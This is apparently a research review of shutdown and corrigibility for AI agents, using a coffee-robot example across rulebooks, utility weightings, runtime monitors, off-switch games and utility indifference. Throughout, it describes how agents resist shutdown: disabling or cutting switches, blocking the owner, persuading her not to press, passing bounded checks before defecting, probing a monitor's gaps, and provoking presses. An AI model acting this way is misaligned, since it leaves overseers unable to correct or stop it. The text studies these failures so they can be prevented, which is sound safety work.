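### Rulebooks and minimum-violation planning

A self-driving car can face situations in which every option breaks some rule, and it must still choose the least bad one. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a method they developed at the self-driving car company nuTonomy, which for this reason has no concept of infeasibility. Each rule assigns every possible outcome a number, with 0 for full compliance and higher numbers for worse violations. A rulebook is a set of rules with priorities between them. One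 outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, it breaks some higher-ranked rule less badly.

For example, a car that cannot brake in time for an obstacle should cross a double line if "do not collide" ranks above "do not cross the line". If crossing would mean hitting an oncoming car, the right choice may depend on liability. Censi and colleagues split the collision rule in two and rank avoiding collisions for which the car is at fault above avoiding those that others cause. The car then stays in its lane and hits the obstacle.

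Censi and colleagues focus mainly on what a car should do when it has to break a rule. A speed rule that scores 0 for compliance and 1 for any violation gives a car that is already speeding no reason to slow down, so they suggest counting the time spent above the limit. Likewise, under a yes-or-no shutdown rule, a robot whose fuse has blown is already in violation and incurs no further penalty for locking the door. If the rule instead counts the seconds during which the owner cannot stop the robot, the robot has a reason to report the fault quickly.

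A rulebook can leave two rules unranked, letting its implementers choose freely between them. That freedom is useful when a car can either pass close to an obstacle in its lane or cross the line to keep its distance. It would be dangerous if the rules were "keep the switch working" and "bring the coffee". Giving those two rules equal rank would be no safer, because Censi and colleagues allow engineers to merge equally ranked rules into a weighted sum, which brings back the penalty and its break-even point.

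Censi and colleagues also show that adding a rule to an existing rulebook is guaranteed to preserve the earlier preferences only if the new rule goes at the bottom. An engineer who adds a shutdown rule late has to put it at the top. Some of the robot's earlier choices should then change, so she has to check all of them again.

When the rules form a single ranking from most to least important, the rulebook gives the lexicographic order that engineers use in minimum-violation planning. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013) describes the aim as finding a path that satisfies the most important parts of a specification when no path satisfies all of it. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) gives each rule both a place in a hierarchy and a weight.

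Halder and colleagues apply this approach to a car stuck behind a broken-down vehicle. Avoiding a collision comes first, making progress second and staying in lane third. The planner scores each route on the three rules in that order, and lower scores are better. Passing the vehicle and returning promptly to the lane scores 0, 1, 1, so the car chooses it over passing without returning (0, 1, 3), waiting in the lane (0, 5, 0) and a route that collides (1, 4, 0).

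Halder and colleagues pack the scores into one number so that ordinary software can solve the problem. They use binary digits, but decimal digits show the idea. The routes become 011, 013, 050 and 140, and the smallest number marks the best route. This works because the scores are whole numbers no greater than 9. A lower-ranked score of 200 would carry into the digits of the rule above it and could outweigh that rule. A sum can therefore reproduce a strict order if the scores move in fixed steps and every lower-ranked score has a known maximum. Without fixed steps, a difference on a higher rule could be too small to outweigh the lower ones, which is another reason Halder and colleagues first sort violations into intervals.

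Their planner runs only after another planner has failed to find a route that satisfies every rule. Because its routes break rules on purpose, Halder and colleagues recommend that a human operator or an independent verification system approve each one, a safeguard that would also suit a coffee robot. Without approval, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

### Five utility terms and what they prove

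*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, by the computer scientist Aran Nayebi, contains the most detailed ranking for shutdown. An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it. Nayebi starts from an impossibility result for agents that maximise a single stream of rewards. No single reward function makes such an agent corrigible in every environment where shutdown yields no reward, one action replaces all later rewards with a very large constant, and some catastrophic states carry positive rewards.

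He therefore gives the agent five separate utility terms, in descending order of weight:

- deference, which is +1 for waiting for human approval and −1 for acting without it or shutting itself off;
- switch access, which falls when the agent's action changes the probability that the off switch works;
- truthfulness, which is +1 if everything the agent tells people is true and −1 otherwise;
- caution, which falls when an action changes how well the agent could achieve a range of other goals;
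- the task itself, with a value between −B and B.

Nayebi calls the combination lexicographic, but the agent maximises a weighted sum of the five terms. The sum behaves like a strict order because the weights are far enough apart. Writing a₁ to a₅ for the weights and c for the smallest possible loss of caution above zero, he requires

- a₁ > a₃ + a₄/2 + Ba₅,
- a₃ > a₄/2 + Ba₅,
- a₄ > (2B/c)a₅.

With B and c both equal to 1, the weights 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 meet these conditions. The same weights fail if the robot moves from single cups to a conference worth 1,000, because a₄ would have to exceed 2,000. The designer can choose new weights or rescale the task so that the conference counts as 1 and a cup as 0.001. Either way, she has to know the highest stakes in advance. The penalty of 1 would also have been safe if nobody ever gave the robot an order worth more than 100.

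Nayebi's first theorem concerns the one-round game in which the agent acts, waits or shuts itself off. If the weights meet the three conditions, an agent following any optimal policy waits, tells the truth, chooses the message with the least impact and pursues the task only within those limits. This holds however little the human knows and however badly she decides. The proof is short because the agent's largest reward is for waiting itself. The weight on switch access appears in none of the conditions, since an agent that waits already leaves the switch alone. The theorem shows that a large enough reward for deference outweighs a bounded task.

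An obedient agent can still do harm. In Nayebi's example, acting is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1, and an inattentive human approves everything, so the agent asks permission and loses 2 every time. To prove that people benefit on average, Nayebi has to assume that the human says "off" whenever she should expect shutdown to be better, and that shutdown is not harmful on average.

A second theorem allows for errors in learning the five terms and in planning. The chance that the agent acts without approval, lies or has an avoidable impact is at most a constant times the total error. With the weights 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, the constant is 7/3. To keep the chance of failure below 1 in 100 with a perfect planner, the learned utility must be within about 0.001 of the true one for every possible history, including untested ones.

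The third theorem extends the result to many rounds and to agents that create other agents, which inherit the five terms. It needs much stronger conditions, because a small gain from disobeying now might bring benefits in every later round. Nayebi writes in the appendix that suitable weights exist only for discount factors g below 1/3 at best. At 1/3, a reward five steps away counts for 1/243 of its value, so the agent hardly plans ahead. Even 1/3 appears too high, because the theorem requires the margin for caution, which is at most a₄, to exceed 2g/(1 − g) times a sum that includes all four safety weights. Each of those weights is at least a₄, so g has to be below 1/9.

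For more patient agents, the appendix relies on capping the rewards. These agents matter most because the robot with a standing order for daily coffee gained from disabling its switch only when its discount factor, g, was above about 0.904. The bound on failures also grows quickly with time. At a discount factor of 1/3, ten rounds multiply the error by about 29,500.

### What no test can decide

Nayebi also proves that no program can determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. For any computer program, the proof constructs an agent that does nothing while the program runs and violates corrigibility if the program finishes. A perfect corrigibility checker could therefore determine whether any program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

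Engineers can still verify a particular robot. For example, a model checker can examine every state of the 24-state coffee robot. The result rules out a universal checker, such as one that could vet any agent after a hacker has rewritten it. Nayebi shows that the problem becomes tractable if the checker examines only a fixed number of steps. But an agent can pass that check by behaving well for exactly that many steps and then disabling its switch.

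### A two-layer utility

Benavoli and colleagues use a true lexicographic order with two layers. The upper layer concerns only whether the robot follows the shutdown instruction, and the lower layer contains the task. Their robot prefers to be off if the human has said "shut down" and on if she has not. This preference has to depend on the instruction, because a robot with a fixed preference for being on or off would prevent or cause shutdowns, as in Thornley's theorem. Nothing in the lower layer can outweigh the upper one, so the number of tasks no longer matters.

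One recommendation is for designers to build in the upper layer and let the robot learn only the lower one from human choices. If the training data omit the human's instructions and she preferred a shutdown in most of the cases, the robot will learn that she always prefers it. If she preferred that the robot keep running in most of them, it will learn to resist shutdown.

Benavoli and colleagues consider shutdown easier to rank first than "do not kill", because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for its consequences. For example, an autopilot can hand over to a pilot. Their robot also avoids the problem of tiny risks, because in their model it decides with certainty whether it shuts down. A physical robot can only make a shutdown more or less likely. If its upper layer contains a probability, a one-in-a-billion risk again keeps it from moving.

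The model also fixes the instruction before the robot acts, so it leaves out a robot that locks the door to keep its owner from saying "shut down". The same trick defeated the rule "if press, then off". To cover this case, the upper layer would have to rank the owner's ability to give the instruction as well as the robot's response.

### A monitor outside the planner

Engineers can also leave the planner as it is and have a separate program check each action before the robot carries it out. Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, built such a monitor for robots controlled by a language model. A person writes constraints in English, a language model translates them into LTL, and an expert checks the formulas. Software then turns the formulas into an automaton, which uses a finite set of states to track what has happened so far. If the next action would violate a constraint,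 the monitor blocks it and sends the language model the reason, so the model can propose another action.

Yang and colleagues tested the monitor with GPT-4 on 20 simulated household tasks, with one to five constraints at a time. These are the results for tasks that involved handling objects:

| Set-up | Tasks completed | Runs without a violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language model without the constraints | 94% | 30% |
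| Language model given the constraints in experts' English | 96% | 62% |
| Monitor with unchecked formulas | 88% | 94% |
| Monitor with expert-checked formulas | 98% | 100% |

The next experiment placed up to ten constraints on Spot, a four-legged robot. The language model that was only given the constraints completed 98% of its tasks, but it obeyed every constraint in only 34% of runs, and in none when there were more than five. With the monitor, it completed 98% and violated no constraints. When the constraints contradicted the task, the monitored robot safely abandoned the task, while the others tried to finish it and violated the constraints.

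Yang and colleagues' score of 100% depends on the assumption that the monitor always has correct information about which statements are true and what each action will do. In the robot tests, they also assume correct translations and no mechanical failures. Under those conditions, a monitor that blocks every violation has to score 100%. The experiment does show that the robot can still finish its work when actions are blocked, and that a language model is unreliable at following many constraints by itself.

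The monitor joins the constraints with "and", so all of them have to hold and none outranks another. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the robot puts a book on a shelf and tries to stop. The monitor rejects the stop because one constraint requires the robot to visit the television once the book is on the shelf, and another requires it to put the mail on an office table. After it has done both, the monitor rejects a second attempt because the robot has passed through the hallway and must still visit a statue. In this example the robot had decided to stop, and no human had pressed a switch. But if an engineer gave the same monitor the rule "eventually bring coffee" and sent shutdown commands through it, it could block the owner's order to stop. The engineer should restrict the monitor to prohibitions or let the shutdown command bypass it.

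More recent work places checks at several points. Halder and colleagues' car needs approval for a whole route before it drives. Kim and colleagues, who reviewed research up to April 2026 on robots that handle objects, distinguish checks on the plan, on the actions a policy proposes, and on the robot's movement during execution. They found little evidence for checks on proposed actions and weak formal support for long tasks that involve physical contact. They also warn that making one layer safe does not make the whole robot safe. A mistake in interpreting the order can pass every later check and cause no harm until the robot touches something.

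A monitor can check only what its vocabulary can describe. In the household tests, the vocabulary covered where the robot was, what it was holding or touching, where objects were, and whether they were open or switched on. It had no term for whether a person could reach a button. A coffee robot would pass if it parked a tray rack in front of its switch or persuaded its owner not to press it. Adding a term for "the owner can stop the robot" would require a sensor or a calculation to determine when that is true. The monitor also has no access to the reason for an action, so it can't distinguish moving a chair to clear a path from moving it to block the owner's path.

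The explanations that help a cooperative language model could also help a robot that maximises deliveries to find these gaps, since the robot can learn from each rejected plan what the monitor detects. The monitor doesn't change the robot's objective, so for the conference, a working switch still lowers the robot's expected value by 10. The robot therefore has a reason to use any way past the monitor that lowers its expected value by less than 10.

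## The view that the robot should be unsure of its objective

Russell proposes replacing the coffee robot's fixed objective with three principles, which would remove its reason to get past a monitor. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lists them: the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. On this view, the owner's reaching for the off switch is evidence about what she wants, just as her order for coffee is.

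Researchers call a model of this kind an assistance game. A human and a machine share one payoff, but only the human knows how much each outcome is worth, so the machine has to learn this from her while it helps her. The off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse, is an assistance game with only one decision about one action.

### Why waiting pays

Let the action be carrying a cup of coffee across the room, and let U be its value to the owner. U is negative if the action would do more harm than good. She knows U, while the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot moves first and has three options:

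- It can bypass the switch and act at once, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. The owner then either lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.

Acting at once has the expected value E[U]. Without consulting the owner, the robot can therefore expect at most max(E[U], 0), the larger of E[U] and 0. If it waits and she makes no mistakes, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. That yields max(U, 0) in each case and E[max(U, 0)] on average. Whatever U is, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0, and the same holds for the averages:

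E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

So waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem in decision theory that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision.

For example, suppose the robot assigns a 0.7 chance that the owner wants her coffee, making U +10, and a 0.3 chance that a toddler has crawled into its path, making U −20. Acting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. Disabling the switch and acting would lower the robot's own expected score by 6 compared with waiting.

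The owner may also make mistakes. If she answers wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or harmful, she allows the good action with probability 1 − e and the harmful one with probability e. Waiting is then worth 7(1 − e) − 6e = 7 − 13e, which is more than 1 only if e is below 6/13, or about 0.46.

Uncertainty about U gives the robot a reason to wait only if the owner's decision to press the switch depends on U. If she pressed it at random half the time, waiting would be worth 0.5 and acting would be worth 1, so the robot would do better to act. An MDP that treats her decision as a chance event cannot represent this dependence.

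The advantage of waiting also disappears if the robot is certain that U is +10. Acting is then worth 10 and waiting is worth 10 − 10e. The two tie if she never errs, but any chance of error gives the robot a reason to disable the switch, as the original coffee robot had.

### What a press tells the robot

With e at 0.1, the owner presses the switch in 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 34% of cases, and in 27 of those 34 the coffee would have done harm. After a press, the robot therefore raises its estimate of the chance of harm from 30% to about 79%, and expects carrying on to be worth about −13.8. Because the press is evidence that she does not want the coffee now, the robot expects stopping to satisfy her preferences better than delivering it, and would have no reason to ignore the press even if it could.

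Thorstad uses the same idea against Thornley's theorem, which concerns an agent's preferences before anyone has asked it to shut down. If an agent cares about human preferences, a request to shut down changes what it should expect to happen if it carries on. The agent also cares whether it has defied a request, even if the outcomes are otherwise the same.

A fixed error rate is a crude model of a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead model the human as "noisily rational", meaning she errs more often when less is at stake. She allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more errors. At β = 10, she wrongly stops the +10 action 27% of the time and wrongly allows the −20 action 12% of the time. Waiting is then worth about 4.4, still well above the value of 1 for acting without waiting.

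If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait, compared with its next best option, is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π is the probability that she allows the action, π′ is how steeply this probability rises with U, and C is the event that she overrides what the robot would have done. The first term is what the robot gains because her choices depend on U, and this gain grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would lose if she pressed the switch at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the bell curve and the noise formula, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics, whatever the shape of its beliefs and her errors.

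Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested how uncertain the robot should be in a version of the game where it gets a noisy observation of what the customer wants. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the quality of that observation. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait for her permission but less useful, because a robot that is less sure what she wants is worse at choosing what to propose. The loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

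### A robot with the wrong model

The derivation assumes that the robot's probabilities are right. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a single programming error can violate this assumption. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an older name for assistance games.) In his example, a robot can choose a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50. In one robot out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, so that robot calculates the risky option's value as either 2 or 54.

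The faulty robot is still uncertain about θ, but its uncertainty no longer helps. Under both of its hypotheses, the risky option is better than shutting down, so it can only explain an order to stop as a human mistake. In the 5% of cases where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, it ignores the order and the human loses 50. This lowers the expected value of using the robot by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, no way of giving orders can make the robot worth using on average.

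Carey then hard-codes the robot to shut down whenever the human tells it to. The human can now order the safe option and stop any robot that takes the risky one. This strategy is worth 0.9 on average. But if the robot can avoid the state in which the override works, the faulty robot avoids it and the loss returns. Carey says a wrong prior, meaning the probabilities the robot starts with, can cause the same failure as a wrong sign.

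One reply is that any method fails if implemented wrongly. Defenders of assistance games also propose making the robot uncertain about its model of the human, or giving it many models, so that a surprising order can shift its beliefs. This helps with errors that the designers can represent as alternatives. Carey answers that a shutdown button is for cases where every other assurance has failed, so it should not depend on a correct prior and a correct reward function. He wants a small shutdown module whose code engineers can verify separately. This is the better standard for a last resort, because the person pressing the switch usually doesn't know which part of the robot is wrong.

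*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds that even an agent that values learning may not learn our actual preferences. Some agents may not value learning at all, and the comparison with free information gives those agents no reason to wait.

### When the robot knows better

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) raise the opposite objection in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, arguing that a robot that always obeys is limited by its owner's mistakes. In their example, which resembles Russell's preschool run, a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but should not let a child do so.

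In Milli and colleagues' model, a human repeatedly orders one of several actions. Each action's value is a weighted sum of its features, such as speed or heat for coffee. Only the human knows the weights, and the robot estimates them from her orders. They prove that the best such robot never does worse on average than a blindly obedient one, and that the two behave identically only if the human never errs. As the robot learns, it comes to obey only the orders that are best for her, and its advantage over blind obedience comes entirely from the orders it refuses.

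This result also depends on the robot having a correct model. In simulations with ten actions and ten relevant features, a robot whose model lacked some of the features disobeyed more than it should have, and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. A robot whose model had irrelevant extra features was more obedient and still did better than the blindly obedient one. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving the robot too many features rather than too few, and making it err on the side of obedience for now.

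They also show how a model can make an order impossible to obey. For example, suppose a robot scores three actions by weighting two features, whose values are (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). For any weights, the first and third actions have opposite scores and the second scores 0, so the second can never be the only best choice. If the second action is "stop", another action always scores at least as high, however often the robot's owner orders it to stop.

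Milli and colleagues propose a trial period in which the robot obeys every order for a fixed number of rounds. It checks how often its estimate, based on a single order, would have led it to obey that order. If the rate is low, its model is probably missing something, and it stays obedient. In their simulations, this improved the results of robots with missing features and did not worsen the others' results after the trial. Carey found a case that this check misses. If the robot's software confuses a good action with a bad one, the human appears to choose the same action every time, and the robot concludes that its predictions are perfect. After the trial, it performs the bad action forever, so if the good action was shutting down, it never shuts down.

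*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate about treating a shutdown as evidence, which Milli and colleagues consider a feature and Carey considers a bug. Milli and colleagues' argument is convincing for ordinary orders. If an owner asks for coffee and the robot brings decaf because she has been sleeping badly, she can still correct it. But if the robot refuses to stop, she loses the means of correcting it. An owner could reasonably want the robot to use its judgement about coffee but not about the off switch.

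### Disabling the switch in order to learn

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about U only from the owner's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide. In the example, a robot that disables the switch and then finds out for certain whether a toddler is in the way can expect 7, the same as if it waits for an owner who never errs. If she errs with probability 0.1, the robot can expect only 5.7 from waiting, so it gains 1.3 by disabling the switch.

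The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports an exchange on this between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Russell replies that continuing to observe is also an action, and the owner may object to it, for example because the robot is blocking a railway track. He says the robot should ask first unless it is certain that she won't object. In the coffee example, a robot that expects disabling the switch to make her worse off by more than 1.3 will leave it alone. Russell sees no problem with the robot continuing to observe if it is sure that this is harmless.

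Yudkowsky worries that once the robot has learned all it can, it will maximise the average of its remaining beliefs. If this average is far from what people want, pressing the off switch no longer changes its plans. A robot that foresees this already has a reason to resist shutdown. Russell answers that this requires a prior that gives the truth no chance. A prior that excluded the truth but included something 0.1% different would still give people at least 99.9% of what they could have had. Yudkowsky doubts that anybody knows how to write a rule that ends up so close. According to the post, they disagree about whether the robot's model of human preferences can be wrong in a way that no evidence corrects.

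A milder version of the problem appears when the game has several rounds. In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave describe a game with 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other +1. The robot proposes the bad action and the human tells it to shut down. The robot stays on because it might still earn her something. It does nothing for the rest of the round, then proposes the other action in the next. Freedman and Gleave fix this by letting the human say "wait" as well as "shut down". If she chooses "shut down" when she could have said "wait", the robot can conclude that it has nothing better to offer.

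Asking also takes her time. If an action has a 99% chance of being worth +10 to her and a 1% chance of being worth −20, the robot expects 9.7 from acting and 9.9 from waiting for her answer, so it stops asking when the time a question takes is worth more than 0.2 to her. Freedman and Gleave think this may be what people want, since a robot that asked before picking up every mug would be useless. They distinguish acting without asking from refusing an explicit order to stop, and suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree.

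### What the owner cannot see

Russell also co-wrote a paper that limits the original result. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) models a human and a machine that each know something the other doesn't. The machine sometimes does better by bypassing the human, even though she makes no mistakes and the two share a payoff.

In their example, someone wants an assistant to delete files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has a piece of code that works on only one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

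| Her system | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, she learns nothing about the code from its waiting. She lets the code run on version 2.0, where the average payoff is +2, and refuses on version 1.0, where it is −1, so always waiting is worth 1. The assistant can do better by running the code for 1.0 without asking and waiting only with the code for 2.0. Running without asking loses at most 1, and when the assistant waits, she can infer that it has the code for 2.0. This policy is worth (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, and no policy is worth more.

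Garber and colleagues prove that always waiting is among the best policies if the human knows everything relevant that the machine knows. If the machine knows everything relevant that the human knows, it never needs to wait. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the machine wait less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always waits if the human sees only the first digit of the version number. If she sees the full number, the assistant runs one of the two kinds of code without asking, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

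If the machine can report everything it observes to her, always waiting is again among the best policies. But Garber and colleagues show that letting it send only a few messages can make it wait less. To give a full report, the coffee robot might have to send every sensor reading from the trip, which its owner has no time to read.

Garber and colleagues argue that this matters even though the machine bypasses the human only when that raises her own payoff, because the payoff in the model may leave out part of what she cares about. The owner of the coffee robot may value being able to stop it, apart from the coffee and the spills. If the payoff omits that, the shutdown requirement is missing again, and the robot will give up her ability to stop it in exchange for better deliveries.

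### Whether the specification problem has only moved

A designer still has to specify the prior and the model of the human, and small changes to either can restore the robot's incentive to resist. If the coffee robot is built to assume that its owner errs 1 time in 10, it waits only while its estimated chance of harm is above 1 in 19. It therefore waits if the designer sets that chance at 0.3, but disables its switch if the designer sets it at 0.05, perhaps because the deliveries have gone well so far.

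Modelling the human is harder than choosing a single error rate. The blogger had rewritten his 2022 post several times that day, and wondered whether a machine would infer that he liked writing and deleting articles. People may also lack a settled preference. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* therefore allows for a human who can't say which of two options is better, either because she can't think it through or because she has several aims.

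The post concludes from such difficulties that learning preferences moves the problem to the rules for learning, which designers now have to get right the first time. Russell replies that writing an algorithm for square roots is real progress over guessing the square root of one enormous number. Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly simpler than a list of them. But he argues that this doesn't help with shutdown, because a machine with a slightly wrong rule would resist attempts to correct the rule.

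Russell's comparison shows why learning is a better way to specify everything people want from a robot, but the narrower shutdown requirement can be stated without a theory of how human behaviour reveals human preferences. The two approaches can also be combined. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* builds its ranked utility terms on the off-switch game, and Carey thinks that an assistance game could include his separate shutdown module, provided that the robot has no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, even if its prior or its reward function is wrong. Uncertainty about the objective cannot guarantee this, because the robot with the wrong sign was also uncertain.

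## The view that the robot should have no stake in being shut down

Some researchers try to remove the robot's incentive to tamper with its off switch by designing its preferences about shutdown so that it loses nothing when someone presses the switch, even if the rest of its objective is wrong.

### Why a rule or uncertainty may not be enough

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, considered adding penalties to a machine's objective for actions such as deceiving people or blocking the shutdown button. The machine may still do better if it keeps running, so it has a reason to look for ways of influencing people that its definition of "deception" misses. Soares and colleagues object to this search even if it is likely to fail, because the programmers have written code that will harm them if it succeeds. They compare adding the penalties to fixing a toaster that burns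 bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil, which they say nobody should do.

They also doubt that uncertainty about the objective is enough to stop a machine resisting shutdown. In their example, a machine has to maximise people's internal satisfaction and doesn't yet know whether opiates or stimulants work better. It will learn from people's reactions, but it will resist anyone who tries to switch it off to stop the drugging, because it has no doubt that satisfaction is the right thing to maximise.

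Engineers could instead train the machine not to tamper with its button by giving it less reward whenever it stops someone from reaching the button. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, argues that nobody could be confident in the result. The machine might have learned to avoid only the tricks that came up in training, and might still build a decoy button or get another machine to block the real one. Its aversion to tampering might also be too weak to hold when it finds an unusually good opportunity. The coffee robot's penalty failed in the same way, since it protected the switch when the robot was fetching single cups but not at the conference.

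### What the preferences have to achieve

Soares and colleagues call a machine corrigible if it tolerates or assists people's attempts to correct it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and creates new agents only if they are corrigible too. To study a small part of this, they ask for an objective that meets five conditions:

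- It gives the machine a reason to shut down when someone presses the button.
- It gives the machine no reason to prevent a press.
- It gives the machine no reason to press the button itself or cause someone else to.
- It gives the machine a reason to build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise, the machine pursues its normal task.

Soares and colleagues knew of no objective that met all five of their conditions. Thornley shortens the list to three: the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Neither list requires the agent to repair a broken switch, although Soares and colleagues include repairs in their description of corrigibility.

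### Compensating the robot for a press

Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of *Corrigibility*, had already proposed a way to make a machine indifferent to shutdown in *Utility indifference* (2010). He imagines a person ready to detonate explosives and destroy an AI at the slightest hint of defection. The AI can protect itself by taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, but it would have no reason to do so if it were indifferent to being destroyed.

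For the coffee robot, let a delivered cup count 1 and let a shutdown after a press count c. This compensation is only a number in the robot's calculation, and no money changes hands. If the chance of a press is 1 in 100, then

- leaving the switch alone is worth 0.99 + 0.01c;
- disabling it is worth 1;
- provoking a certain press is worth c.

At c = 0.5 the robot disables the switch, and at c = 2 it provokes a press. The three options are equal only at c = 1. Soares and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If c is low enough, the machine prefers any given action that makes a press less likely to its ordinary behaviour, even if that action harms the task. If c is high enough, the machine will accept harm to its task to make a press more likely. They warn that such a machine might deliberately do harm to convince its programmers to press the button.

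Giving a press of the off switch a fixed value of 1 stops working when the robot's prospects change. If the robot reaches the counter and finds that the café has run out of beans, it expects 0 from carrying on and 1 from a press, so it has a reason to provoke one. Utility indifference therefore sets the compensation for a press to the score the robot would otherwise have expected, which is 1 while the coffee is on its way and 0 when there are no beans. A press then makes no difference to the robot's expected score, and if disabling the switch takes even one extra step, the robot leaves it alone.

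According to Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an encyclopaedia entry, the machine should also want to preserve the switch. Compensation alone does not achieve this. Suppose the coffee robot notices that the wire to its switch is fraying. Repairing the wire would take one step, lowering the value of the trip from 1 to g, the discount factor. A working switch adds nothing to the robot's score, so the robot lets the wire break. If it could save time by using the wire to tie down a loose lid, it would cut the wire.

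Compensation also makes the robot accept absurd bets. Suppose the barista offers it one extra cup if nobody presses the switch on this trip, but takes 1,000 cups if somebody does. The owner loses about 9 cups on average. The robot still takes the bet, because it expects a score of 2 if nobody presses the switch, and compensation brings its score back up to 2 if somebody does. For the same reason, it would choose a slightly shorter route even if a sudden stop there would leave it blocking the fire exit.

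The robot may even gain by arranging when people press the switch. Suppose the coffee machine is broken on half of all days, and the robot sets its compensation in advance at the average reward it expects from trips without a press. Normally that average is 0.5. If the robot can get its owner to press the switch on exactly the days when the machine is broken, every trip without a press ends with coffee, and both the average and the compensation rise to 1. This gives the robot a reason to cause presses, which the compensation was supposed to prevent.

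Thornley thinks the approach shows some promise, but notes that Soares and colleagues found several ways in which such agents fail to be shutdownable. In the forum comment *OK, so we now have n=2 people who read this*, a commenter who wrote a 2019 paper reports a proof that a particular agent meets all five of Soares and colleagues' conditions and a sixth. The proof holds only under stated boundary conditions, so an engineer would have to check that those boundary conditions hold in the café.

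### Why a useful robot takes sides

Thornley looks for the cause of the problem in the structure of the robot's preferences. He calls a full sequence of states and actions a trajectory, whose length depends on when the robot shuts down. His first theorem shows that a robot that cares whether anyone presses its button will try to prevent or cause a press. The theorem would not apply to a robot with no preference either way, but his second theorem shows that a useful robot of this kind is hard to build.

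The second theorem assumes that the robot's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts, but cups of coffee work as well. Suppose the robot can bring between 0 and 5 cups in a short run or in a long one, and prefers more cups to fewer when the runs are equally long. Suppose it is also indifferent between a short run with 3 cups and a long run with 4. Because it prefers a short run with 4 cups to a short run with 3, it must also prefer the short run with 4 to the long run with 4. By the same reasoning, the robot can be indifferent between any given long run and at most one short run. There are 36 pairs of a short and a long run, so it is indifferent in at most 6 of them, and in the other 30 or more it cares how long it runs.

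Making an agent give something up to tamper with its off switch offers little protection. Thornley's third theorem concerns patience, the willingness to give up something now for more later. In his example, an agent patient enough to prefer 101 facts tomorrow to 50 today will give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown that would deprive it of the 101. More patient agents will give up more. Engineers could build impatient agents, but those would be less useful.

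To be sure that a robot leaves its button alone, engineers have to make it violate at least one condition of these theorems. Utility indifference violates the condition that the robot's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available. Thornley would give up completeness instead. The robot could then have a preferential gap between two options, in which it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. If it were indifferent between a short run and a long one, it would prefer whichever offered one extra cup, but with a preferential gap it might still have no preference.

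### Leaving the length of the run to chance

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) call Thornley's proposed pattern Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A coffee robot with this pattern prefers 4 cups to 3 if both runs are equally long, but has no preference between runs of different lengths. Here, the robot "prefers" one option to another if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. It therefore picks a run length at random, then does as well as it can within that length.

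Robots can rarely choose exactly how long they will run, but they can change how likely each length is. Cullen and colleagues report a later proof by Thornley that POST, together with other conditions, implies a rule called Neutrality+. Under this rule, a robot comparing two options that leave the same run lengths possible adds up how well each option would do at each length and ignores how likely the lengths are.

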